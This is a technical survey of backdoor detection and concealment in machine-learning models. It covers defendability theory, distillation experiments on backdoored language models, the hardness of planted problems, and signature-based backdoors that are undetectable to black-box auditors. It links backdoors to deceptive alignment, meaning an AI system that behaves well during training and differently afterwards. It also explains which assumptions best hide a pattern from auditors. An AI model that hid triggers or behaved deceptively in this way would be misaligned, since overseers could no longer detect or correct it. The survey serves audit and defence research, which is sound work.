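An auditor may be able to recognize a trigger when it arrives in an input, even if random tests would almost never find it beforehand. The parity network with the forty-bit trigger is an example. If the auditor knows that the clean network computes some parity, they can label 110 random strings with the network and relearn the parity by Gaussian elimination. The chance that any of these strings contains the trigger is about one in ten billion, so the trigger almost certainly doesn't affect the relearned parity. When a triggered string arrives later, the relearned parity disagrees with the network, and the auditor flags the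 string.

Christiano and colleagues turn this idea into a general theory. In full, their game between attacker and defender has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from a class F. All functions in the class output 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
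4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the full description of the function, may draw random inputs labelled by it, and must accept or reject.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger x*, because otherwise even an extremely simple class could be impossible to defend. Consider "spike" functions, each of which outputs 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. If the attacker saw x* first, they could make f the spike at x* and f* a spike at some other random string. The two functions would differ on only two strings. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a spike at a random string and an unrelated random input, so no defender could beat a coin flip.

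This trick fails when the attacker must choose f first. The original spike is almost certainly not at x*, so the backdoored function has to output 1 there. A clean function almost never outputs 1 on a random input, so the defender can reject whenever the output is 1.

### Relearning and voting

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of winning depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the size d of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce all 2ᵈ patterns of labels. For parities over any subset of 100 bits, d is 100. A class with a higher dimension is more flexible and takes more examples to learn. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is 1 − Θ(dε), or ½ if that is larger, so the defender's chance of losing is proportional to dε, up to constant factors, until it reaches ½.

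The defender's method adapts a 2022 result by Hanneke and co-workers on poisoned training data. The defender draws m − 1 random inputs, labels them with the given function, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. A prediction strategy published by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 has an error rate of at most d/m. The defender repeats this r times with fresh samples, and rejects if more than half of the predictions disagree with the function's actual output.

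The sample size m involves a trade-off. A larger sample makes each prediction more accurate, but it is also more likely to include an input that the backdoor affects. The proof sets m to about 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of a contaminated sample at or below one in five. There are two ways to lose:

- If the function is clean, the defender loses only when at least half of the predictions are wrong. The expected share of wrong predictions is at most d/m, so by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most 2d/m.
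- If the function is backdoored, the defender loses only if contaminated samples or ordinary prediction errors spoil at least a quarter of the votes. Ordinary errors do so with probability at most 4d/m. Contamination does so with probability at most e^(−r/200), which becomes negligible with enough votes.

Averaging the two cases gives a loss of 3d/m, plus a term that shrinks as r grows.

Suppose the class has VC dimension 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. Then m is about 200,000 and 3d/m is 0.015, so the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. With 2,000 votes, contamination adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the loss, but the defender has to label about 400 million examples. The guarantee also allows false alarms on up to 1% of clean inputs. If the bank screened 100,000 honest loan applications this way, it could flag about 1,000 of them.

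If d = 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in 10,000, m falls to about 2,000 and 3d/m is 1.5. The proof then guarantees the defender nothing better than the 50% that comes from guessing. For this d, the guarantee exceeds 50% only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 30,000.

Some of this weakness comes from the proof's loose constants, but an attacker can also exploit a flexible class directly. Christiano and colleagues describe an attacker who takes 1,000 inputs that the class can label in any pattern, gives 999 of them probability ε each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The original function has random labels on the 999 inputs, and the backdoor changes one of those labels. Because the labels were already random, the changed function looks like any other. Against this attacker, no defender can win more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 of the time, where d = 1,000.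 That limit is 99.95% for a backdoor on one input in a million, about 95% for one in 10,000, and 50%, the same as guessing, for one in 999.

A variant of the defence uses the function the defender received, f′, instead of discarding it. The defender picks a random function h from the class, with probability proportional to e^(−m|h−f′|) times a prior weight, where |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs on which h and f′ disagree. The defender then checks whether h and f′ agree on the suspicious input. A small backdoor barely changes these probabilities, so h usually behaves like the original function. With a suitable prior, the guarantee is only a logarithmic factor weaker than that of relearning, and the defender needs a single draw instead of many relearned copies.

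### From learnable to defendable

The 1994 prediction strategy takes exponential time, but the proof only requires an accurate way to predict labels, so an efficient PAC learner can replace it. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ once ε is below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ. For 99% confidence, the proof uses 922 votes.

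Parities are defendable by this argument, because the defender can relearn them with Gaussian elimination. This works because the examples have no label noise if the given function is itself a parity. Gradient descent would struggle to relearn them, but the defender may use any algorithm.

The defender also has the function's description and can run it on inputs they choose, so a class that is learnable only with queries can be defendable too. Polynomial-size decision trees are an example. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that learns them from uniformly random examples alone, but one exists for learners that can make queries. For uniformly random inputs, they also give a much faster defence that inspects the tree without relearning it.

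The converse is false, because a class can be defendable without being learnable. Christiano and colleagues prove this in a model where every program can consult the same random oracle, an infinite table of random bits. Their class has one function for each n-bit key, and the function's value at x is the table's entry for the key and x together. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoor and the defender can always accept. An efficient learner fails because the labels look random to anyone without the key.

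In that example, the defender wins only because the attacker cannot insert a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues extend the class by letting each function override its value on one input, which is listed in the function's description. The attacker can now always insert a backdoor, but the defender can read the description and check whether the suspicious input is the listed one. They conjecture that a similar class exists without the oracle if one-way functions exist. They did not have a natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

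Relearning has no such guarantee for neural networks in general. Polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, are not efficiently defendable under cryptographic assumptions. The VC bound is also very demanding for modern models. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which developed the theory, puts a neural network's VC dimension close to its number of parameters. With a billion parameters, the guarantee would beat a coin flip only for backdoors that affect fewer than one input in 30 billion, and each relearned copy would need more than six billion examples. ARC points out that networks often learn from far fewer examples than VC bounds suggest, which would also help the defence.

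### Triggers that are not random

The relearned copies are wrong on some inputs, and the proof works only if the trigger is unlikely to be one of those inputs. In the example with a dimension of 1,000 and samples of 200,000, each copy may be wrong on up to 0.5% of inputs, so a random trigger is rarely one of them. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input that most of the copies get wrong.

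ARC developed the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. The original function represents a system that behaves well everywhere, and the trigger represents an input with clues that training is over. The requirement that ε be small seems reasonable, because if the deceptive system often differed from the well-behaved one on training inputs, ordinary training would tend to remove the bad behaviour. The assumption that triggers are random is much harder to justify, because the trigger would depend on the system's own reasoning about its situation.

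ARC also doubts that a relearned model would be free of deception. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, training a new one from scratch could do so again. The copies would then agree with the original on the inputs where it acts deceptively, and the defender would have nothing to flag.

### What a copy inherits

The practical version of relearning is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs. Experiments with language models show that what the student learns from the teacher depends heavily on how it is trained.

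In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse any request that contained a trigger, which they did 99% to 100% of the time. All the student models trained on the same kind of prompts, without backdoor examples. Students that learned from the teacher's written answers refused only 1.1% of triggered requests on average, about the same as models with no such training. Students that learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word refused 57.5% on average, and one reached 85.5%. An auditor who wants a clean copy should therefore train it on sampled answers, even though the full probabilities contain more information.

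The prompts have to be clean too. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, put a trigger in 150 of the 3,000 prompts they used for distillation. That is far more than the proof allows, which is an average of at most 0.2 affected inputs per sample. With the trigger at the end of the request, students refused 95% to 97% of triggered requests on average. Many of them learned to do this without the teacher. Llama and Gemma students trained on human-written answers plus the 150 poisoned examples still refused about 90% of the time.

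A contaminated copy can still be useful, because it may respond to different inputs than the original model. The Gemma teachers in this experiment reacted to the trigger anywhere in a request, but their students reacted only when it came at the end. Comparing teacher and student on requests with the trigger in the middle would therefore still expose the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues recommend that auditors try several trigger positions and also train a student without the teacher.

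Properties that affect a model's behaviour broadly are more likely to carry over to a student trained on its outputs. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on the training questions of a science benchmark, then trained a small student only on number sequences from that teacher. The student's score on the benchmark's test questions rose from 50% to 56%. Training on number sequences from an ordinary teacher instead lowered the score from 50% to 47%.

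Preferences can spread in the same way. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that students pick up a teacher's preferences, such as one for owls, from number sequences alone. Their theory suggested that teacher and student must start from the same initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that, in small language models, shared initial weights make a large difference but are not necessary. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among them. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, only 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

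An auditor can therefore weaken this kind of inheritance by building the copy from an unrelated model, but this may not remove it. If a hidden objective slightly changed a model's behaviour on most inputs, the copies might share the change, and the vote would reveal no disagreement.

A capability that the model never shows raises a different problem, because the outputs used for relearning don't reveal it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, then trained it to imitate a model that had seen only English. The two models' outputs became nearly identical, even on Korean text. But when both were fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only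 model did.

This difference could serve as a test. The auditor could train a fresh copy on the model's outputs, fine-tune both the original and the copy on a suspected capability, and see whether the original learns it faster. Lee and colleagues found such a gap between models in which standard methods had suppressed a capability and fresh copies distilled from those models. The auditor would still have to know which capability to test for.

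## When can a planted pattern not be told from noise?

Relearning works because the auditor can run the model on any input and obtain a label. With a training set, or the weights of a single layer, the auditor has only a fixed table of numbers to compute on. Theorists model this situation with planted problems, in which an examiner receives either pure noise or noise containing a secret pattern and must decide which it is. In many of these problems, the pattern is detectable in principle even when it is much too faint for any known efficient algorithm to detect. Backdoors hidden in a model's weights rely on gaps of this kind.

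### A clique among 10,000 vertices

We make a random graph by flipping a fair coin for each pair of vertices and drawing an edge if it comes up heads. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair shares an edge. In the planted clique problem, someone secretly picks k vertices of a random graph and adds all the missing edges between them.

In a random graph with 10,000 vertices, the largest clique usually has about 21 members. The usual threshold for detecting a planted clique is 2 log₂ n, or about 27 members. A random graph contains 2 × 10⁻²⁶ cliques of that size on average, so an examiner who found one could be sure that someone had planted it. But an examiner who searched for it by checking every set of 27 vertices would have about 10⁸⁰ sets to check.

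*Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, by Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012), describes a version of this search as the fastest known method for cliques well below √n. The search checks every set of 2 log n vertices and, for each clique it finds, looks at the vertices connected to every vertex in that clique. The running time is about n to the power log n. Theorists call this quasi-polynomial because it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

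Efficient methods need a larger clique. An ordinary vertex has about 5,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 50. A planted clique of 800 gives each member about 400 extra neighbours, so the members are the vertices with the most edges. A clique of 100 adds only about 50, which is too little to notice among 10,000 vertices.

Spectral methods do better. They write the graph as a matrix, with +1 for an edge and −1 for a missing one, and compute its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the entries line up along a single direction. For pure noise this is about 2√n, or 200, and a planted clique of 200 raises it to about 250. The effect disappears when the clique shrinks to about √n = 100 members. Refinements can lower this threshold by a constant factor, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for cliques of size n^(1/2−δ), for any fixed δ above zero.

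Detecting a clique can be easier than recovering its members. A random graph of this size has about 25 million edges, with a standard deviation of about 3,500. Planting a clique of 200 vertices adds nearly 10,000 edges, or almost three standard deviations. An examiner who only counts edges could therefore be fairly confident that the graph contains a clique, without knowing any of its members.

### Sparse directions and noisy equations

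Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. In sparse PCA, the noise consists of points with d independent Gaussian coordinates, and the planted pattern is a direction of higher variance that involves only k of the d coordinates. In a table of gene activity, for example, 50 of 10,000 genes might tend to rise and fall together.

If the extra variance is a fixed fraction of the ordinary variance, about k log d samples are enough to detect the pattern in principle, but known efficient methods need about k². For the 50 genes, that is roughly 460 samples versus 2,500, ignoring constant factors. In 2013 Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed, for a slightly broader version of sparse PCA, that an efficient detector that works with a number of samples inside this gap would also give an efficient detector for planted cliques of size well below √n.

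In the learning parity with noise problem, the planted pattern is in the labels of random strings. The examiner must tell whether the labels come from a secret parity with noise added or from coin flips.

Here, a detector is enough to recover the secret. To test whether position 7 is part of the secret, the examiner replaces bit 7 of every string with a fresh coin flip, leaves the labels alone, and runs the detector on the altered examples. The labels still fit the same parity if position 7 is not part of the secret, and are pure noise if it is. Running this test on each position, with some repetition to reduce errors, recovers the whole secret.

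Learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, uses whole numbers modulo q instead of bits. The secret is a list of n numbers. Each example consists of a random list of n numbers and one published number. The examiner computes the published number by multiplying the random list and the secret entry by entry, adding up the products modulo q, and adding a small random error. Suppose q is 17 and the secret is (3, 5). The list (4, 7) gives 12 + 35 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17, and an error of 1 makes the published number 14. In the noise case, the published number is random. Gaussian elimination fails because it multiplies and adds equations, which makes the errors grow until they cover the whole range from 0 to 16.

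Continuous LWE is a version of LWE for real-valued data. The inputs are Gaussian vectors x, the secret is a direction u, and the label is the fractional part of γ(u·x) plus a little noise, where γ is large. Another version has no labels, and the points cluster in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to u. Someone who knows u can see the layers by projecting the points onto it. In directions perpendicular to u, the points look like Gaussian noise, and even a slightly wrong guess for u blurs the layers together.

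### Reductions from lattices

A proof that any of these problems is hard would also prove that P ≠ NP, so the evidence for their hardness is indirect. The evidence is strongest for LWE, because researchers can reduce older lattice problems to it.

A lattice is the set of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. In two dimensions it is a slanted grid, and finding its shortest nonzero vector is easy. In n dimensions, every known algorithm takes exponential time even to estimate that vector's length to within a factor polynomial in n. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for this estimate, and later researchers removed the quantum step, though with somewhat worse parameters.

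The quantum algorithm would have to work for every lattice. If even one family of lattices is hard, randomly generated LWE examples are hard too. This helps someone who wants to hide a pattern, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy on almost all the instances that anyone generates. In 2021 Joan Bruna, Regev and co-workers proved a similar reduction for continuous LWE, and a year later Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan reduced LWE directly to continuous LWE.

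Planted clique and parity with noise have no reduction of comparable strength. Researchers believe these problems are hard mainly because many people have tried and failed to solve them efficiently, and because certain types of algorithm provably fail on them.

### How many secrets one query can cover

One such proof, by Feldman and colleagues, covers all algorithms that use statistical queries, which return averages over the data up to a fixed error. It concerns planted biclique, a two-sided variant of planted clique. Each sample is a row of n bits. Most rows are uniformly random, but with probability k/n a row has 1s in the same k secret positions and random bits elsewhere. A table of n such rows contains a hidden block of 1s, about k rows high and k columns wide.

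With n = 10,000 and k = 50, the average of a secret column is 0.5025 instead of 0.5. Averages over 10,000 rows have a standard error of 0.005, twice that difference, so the secret columns don't stand out. The problem is hard only when data are limited. With a million rows, the standard error would be 0.0005, and column averages alone would identify most of the secret columns.

By the theorem, if k is below n^(1/2−δ) for some fixed δ above zero, detecting the biclique takes n^Ω(log n) queries, which is more than any polynomial. The oracle is about as accurate as an average over n rows. The bound has the same form as the running time of the best known algorithm and doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

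The proof relies on the statistical dimension, which is roughly the number of queries needed to detect every possible secret. One query can detect many secrets only if their distributions differ from noise in similar ways. For two secret sets that share j positions, this similarity, or correlation, is (k/n)² × (2ʲ − 1). Two randomly chosen small sets usually share no positions, so their correlation is zero. One query can detect a family of secrets only if the average correlation within the family is above roughly 1/n, the level that n samples can resolve.

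A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. For the correlation to reach 1/n, the sets in a family must share about log₂(n/k²) positions, which is about four when n = 1,000,000 and k = 251. Only a fraction (k/n)⁴ of all possible secrets contain four given positions, so covering all the secrets takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ queries. If k stays at n^0.4 as n grows, the number of shared positions grows in proportion to log n, so the number of queries grows like n raised to a constant multiple of log n.

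Feldman and colleagues point out that most standard methods, including gradient descent, Markov chains, k-means and PCA, can work from averages. The only algorithm they knew of that provably can't is Gaussian elimination. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that much of what an auditor normally tries would fail, but it doesn't cover algebraic methods.

### Low-degree polynomials

The low-degree method considers tests that are polynomials in the entries of the data. If a graph's entries are 1 for an edge and 0 for a missing edge, the number of edges is a polynomial of degree 1, and the number of triangles has degree 3. In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) define the degree-D advantage between a planted distribution P and a noise distribution Q as the largest value of

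(E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) / √Var_Q[f]

over all polynomials f of degree at most D. This advantage counts standard deviations, so it can be larger than 1. For a clique among 10,000 vertices, the edge count alone gives 0.17 at k = 50, 0.70 at k = 100 and 2.8 at k = 200.

Many efficient methods, including the usual eigenvalue tests, behave like polynomials of degree about log n. Building on this observation, Samuel Hopkins conjectured in his 2018 doctoral thesis that no polynomial-time test can reliably tell pattern from noise if the advantage stays bounded as n grows, for degrees up to (log n)^(1+c) with some c above zero. A stronger version of the conjecture is that a bounded advantage up to degree D rules out every algorithm much faster than nᴰ. For cliques of size n^(1/2−δ), the advantage stays bounded at degrees somewhat above log n, which agrees with what the known algorithms can do.

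Researchers have used the method on dozens of problems because calculating the advantage is often much easier than finding a reduction. But it doesn't provide entirely separate support for the statistical-query bounds. Mao (2026) notes in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* that rigorous results connect the two under suitable assumptions.

Gaussian elimination can also detect patterns that low-degree polynomials miss. Suppose an examiner has 110 labeled strings of 100 bits and wants to know whether some noise-free parity produced the labels. Any small group of labels looks like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials do no better than guessing. But elimination quickly checks whether all 110 labels fit a single parity, and random labels would do so only about once in a thousand cases. Lattice reduction, which searches for short vectors in a lattice, is another exception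 because it recovers the secret direction in continuous LWE when there is no noise.

Small amounts of noise defeat both methods. Hopkins therefore required the pattern to remain detectable after a fixed fraction of the entries are replaced with random bits. He also required that relabelling the vertices leave the planted distribution unchanged. Justin Holmgren and Alexander Wein showed in 2021 why the conjecture needs this symmetry. Without it, someone could plant a random codeword from a suitable error-correcting code. Any small set of its bits looks random, but an efficient decoder can detect the codeword even after some corruption.

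### Two counterexamples

The conjecture is false even with these conditions. Buhai and colleagues refuted the ambitious version with a pattern based on polynomials over a finite field. For example, the heights of a random straight line at any two places are unrelated, but together they determine its height everywhere else. Similarly, the values of a random polynomial of degree m look independent at any m + 1 places, but one more value reveals the structure.

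The construction encodes a list of polynomial values in a graph and shuffles its vertices. If noise replaces a fraction ε of the entries, the low-degree advantage is zero up to degree n^(1−O(ε)), so the low-degree conjecture predicts that detection takes time exponential in nearly that power of n. But an algorithm called list decoding can find every polynomial that fits unusually many of the values, even when most of them are wrong. In a purely random graph, no polynomial fits that well. The shuffling hides about log n rows that the decoder needs, and trying all the possibilities takes n^O(log n) steps, which is far fewer than the conjecture predicts but still more than polynomial.

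In their other example, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix reveals the pattern in polynomial time, although the advantage of polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/3) vanishes. The entries of the noise matrix are not independent, so the conjecture does not cover this example. But the example contradicts the common belief that low-degree polynomials capture simple eigenvalue tests.

Mao refuted the polynomial-time version in July 2026. His construction gives each vertex a hidden point, described by a number of bits proportional to log n. Fixed polynomials of degree at most r, where r is at least 3, turn each point into a longer string of bits. A random bilinear rule then uses two vertices' strings to decide whether they share an edge. Bilinear means that if one string is held fixed, the result is a sum, modulo 2, of some of the bits in the other. Finally, a random shuffle hides which vertex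 is which.

Mao chooses the hidden points so that no small group of the longer strings adds up to zero. This makes any group of up to about (log n)^(r−1) edges behave exactly like independent coin flips. The low-degree advantage is therefore zero up to that degree, which is higher than the conjecture requires.

His test exposes the structure in three steps:

1. Pick a few anchor vertices, in a number proportional to log n, and √n other vertices. For each of the other vertices, write down a column of bits that records which anchors it shares an edge with.
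2. Extend each column with the products of its bits, taken up to s at a time, where s is also proportional to log n.
3. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether the extended columns are linearly dependent modulo 2.

In a random graph, the columns are almost always linearly independent. In a planted graph, every original bit is a polynomial of degree at most r in the bits of a hidden point, so every product has degree at most rs. The space of such polynomials has fewer dimensions than there are columns, so the columns must be dependent.

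This test survives noise because it needs only some of the columns to be intact. With 30 anchors and 1% of edges replaced at random, about 74% of columns would have no replaced edges. If there are enough intact columns to be dependent among themselves, the full set is dependent too, whatever the damaged columns contain. The test takes about n² steps, roughly the time needed to read the graph once, and the examiner doesn't have to undo the shuffle or know the noise rate. It works only if the noise rate is below some small constant, but that is enough to contradict the conjecture, which ruled out efficient tests at every fixed rate.

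The low-degree calculations for planted clique and sparse PCA are still correct, and nobody has found algebraic structure in those problems that a similar test could use. But a bounded advantage is now weaker evidence that a new problem is hard, especially if its designer built the pattern with algebra. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains efficiently detectable after noise, but finding a natural condition that does this is an open problem. Hsieh and co-workers proved in 2026 that the method is reliable under a stronger symmetry condition. If every rearrangement of the entries leaves the planted distribution unchanged, a vanishing advantage up to a high enough degree means that no test of any kind works once there is noise.

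### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part conditions has a solution. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for formulas with n variables, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and both results have computer-checked proofs.

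Of the results that depended on ETH, the closest to this topic is a bound on finding cliques in arbitrary graphs. Under ETH, trying all sets of k vertices was essentially the optimal way to find a clique of size k. Lance Fortnow lists this bound among the results that have lost their support, but notes that such results may still be true (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). The refutation doesn't by itself provide a faster way to find cliques.

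The evidence that planted problems are hard does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). ETH is about the hardest formulas, while planted clique is about random graphs, and no one has found a reduction from those formulas to planted clique. The statistical-query lower bound for planted bicliques is proved without any hardness assumption, and the evidence that learning with errors (LWE) is hard comes from lattice problems.

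Translating a planted problem into 3-SAT does not help when the translation adds too many variables. Fortnow explains this for problems such as Subset Sum, and parity with noise has the same difficulty. With 100 secret bits and 1,000 noisy examples, each example involves about 50 bits, and writing its parity as conditions on three variables each takes about 50 extra variables. The formula would have some 50,000 variables, while a direct search has to try only the 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings of the secret bits.

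OpenAI's new algorithm also has no practical effect at realistic sizes. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Still, ETH had stood since 1999, and its refutation is a reason for caution about other assumptions supported mainly by the fact that nobody has found a better algorithm.

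### Lattices with and without structure

Practical cryptosystems usually use structured versions of LWE. In plain LWE, every equation has its own random coefficients, while in Ring-LWE, one random list supplies the coefficients for many equations by shifting its entries and changing some signs. Module-LWE combines several such lists. Reusing lists this way makes keys much smaller but also gives an attacker regularities to exploit.

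In November 2026, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers found that, at the sizes used in the current post-quantum standards, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already infeasible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

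The result matters more for theory, where hardness claims are about what happens as problems grow. A quantum examiner can now solve the affected problems in quasi-polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known, which is similar to the situation for planted clique. The problems may still resist every polynomial-time quantum algorithm, but the stronger assumption that quantum algorithms need nearly exponential time to solve them is false. CIRG expects the attack to be improved soon.

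Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, the kind that plain LWE uses, and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. According to CIRG, the other findings strengthen the theoretical basis for unstructured lattices. Someone hiding a pattern is therefore safer relying on plain or continuous LWE than on Ring-LWE.

Anthropic describes the weaknesses that it and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 as unrelated to its lattice papers, and says that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics. The companies have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders can't yet check whether related assumptions are at risk. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. By that standard, plain LWE has gained some credibility,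 since a capable AI system has attacked it without success.

| Assumption | Main evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted clique is hard well below √n | Statistical-query bound for the two-sided version; low-degree bounds; failed attempts | Stands, with a known quasi-polynomial algorithm |
| Sparse PCA is hard below about k² samples | Reduction from planted clique; low-degree bounds | Stands, but is no firmer than planted clique |
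| Parity with noise is hard | Statistical-query bounds; failed attempts | Stands; the best general algorithm takes time 2^O(n/log n) |
| Plain LWE is hard | Reduction from worst-case lattice problems | Stands against classical and quantum algorithms |
| Continuous LWE is hard | Reductions from lattice problems and from LWE | Stands with noise; lattice reduction solves the noise-free version |
| Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are hard | Reductions from structured lattice problems | Some versions have a quasi-polynomial quantum attack; no better classical attack known |
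| One-way functions exist | Would follow from the hardness of LWE or parity with noise | Unproved, but stands |
| Low-degree conjecture | Agreement with the best algorithms for many problems | False in its quasi-polynomial form (Buhai and colleagues) and its polynomial-time form (Mao) |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | No faster algorithm between 1999 and 2026 | False |

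## What can be hidden from someone who only queries the model?

An auditor with black-box access can choose inputs, unlike the examiner in a planted problem, but can still miss a behaviour because it is rare. Suppose the behaviour appears on a fraction 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs, or about one in 1.1 trillion, like the forty-bit trigger in the parity network. A billion random queries would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 3.3 trillion random queries, which would take about a century at a thousand queries a second.

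### When clever queries help

Flipping single bits exposes a parity because every secret bit affects every answer, but a string that matches 39 of the trigger's forty bits gets the same answer as one that matches none. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves a lower bound for the extreme case, a rule that is true for exactly one string of n bits. As long as at least two candidates remain, the next answer may be "no", which eliminates at most one. The learner therefore needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case.

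A secret password is enough to hide a behaviour from someone who can only query the model. If the password consists of 100 random bits, an auditor who makes a trillion cleverly chosen queries has a chance below 10⁻¹⁸ of finding it, however much computing power they have.

For many functions, queries help less than they do for a parity but more than they do for a password. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2026) compares learning with and without queries for rules that depend on k of n uniformly random bits. With queries, the running time is about 2ᵏ times a polynomial in n. Without them, a statistical-query learner needs time n to a power proportional to k. The paper's own theorem covers the case where the labels may not fit any rule in the class exactly. If the learner must also check that the inputs follow the distribution it relies on, queries give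 at most a polynomial speed-up over random examples.

For some classes, queries don't help at all. Angluin and Kharitonov (1991), in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, showed this under cryptographic assumptions for classes that can express a digital signature check and combine it with any other rule. They take a rule that is hard to learn from examples and make it return 0 on every input without a valid signature. The learner can't sign new inputs itself, and it already knows the answer to any unsigned query.

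### What "undetectable" means formally

Goldwasser and colleagues use signatures in a similar way to hide a backdoor. Their definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train, which receives samples from a data distribution and returns a classifier h with outputs 1 and −1. A backdoor consists of two other efficient algorithms:

- Backdoor receives samples from the same distribution and returns a classifier h′ and a secret key.
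- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ within a fixed distance γ of x such that h′(x′) = −h′(x). This must work for every x in a specified set.

In the bank example, x is a loan application that the classifier would reject, and x′ is the same application with a few digits changed.

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, no efficient test can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns. In the black-box version, the test A has only query access, and its advantage,

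|Pr[A accepts h] − Pr[A accepts h′]|,

must be negligible in a security parameter n, which governs the length of the key. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for auditors who see only averages, such as the overall error rate, and a stronger one for auditors who read every weight.

Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor must leave accuracy almost unchanged. Inputs that trigger the backdoor must therefore be extremely rare in the data.

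### The signature theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, any training procedure can be modified to plant a black-box undetectable backdoor. The backdoored classifier gives the same answer as the original unless the input contains a valid signature. Without the secret signing key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

The proof shows that any successful auditor could be used to forge signatures. The altered classifier only has to check signatures, not create them, so a forger who knows only the public key can build a copy of it. The forger runs the auditor on this copy and checks each query for a valid signature. Until one appears, the auditor gets the same answers the original classifier would give, so it cannot tell the two apart. An auditor with an advantage of 1% must therefore send a validly signed query in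 at least 1% of runs, and the forger can copy it. This is impossible if the signature scheme is secure, because forgeries would then succeed only with negligible probability.

This argument covers every efficient way of choosing queries, including those not yet invented. If the parity network had such a backdoor, 101 queries would still reveal its ten secret positions but nothing about its behaviour on signed inputs.

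A plain password would also defeat an auditor who only sends queries, but anyone who intercepted a triggered input could reuse the password. The signature backdoor prevents this because it is non-replicable, a property Goldwasser and colleagues define by comparing an informed attacker with an uninformed one. Both attackers have the model, but only the informed one can request triggered versions of many inputs. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that get opposite answers, and the informed attacker may not reuse a triggered input. The backdoor is non-replicable if access to triggered inputs improves the chance of success by at most a negligible amount. The definition compares two attackers because many classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the model misclassifies, and an attacker might find those without using the backdoor.

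The proof shows that an uninformed attacker doesn't need the triggered examples. This attacker generates a new pair of keys, puts the new public key into a copy of the model, and signs as many examples as the informed attacker's method requires. Because that method can't forge a signature, any new example it finds must be an ordinary adversarial example, which also works on the original model.

Non-replicability means that a thousand intercepted loan applications would not help an investigator produce another. They would still be useful evidence, since the investigator could run them through the classifier again.

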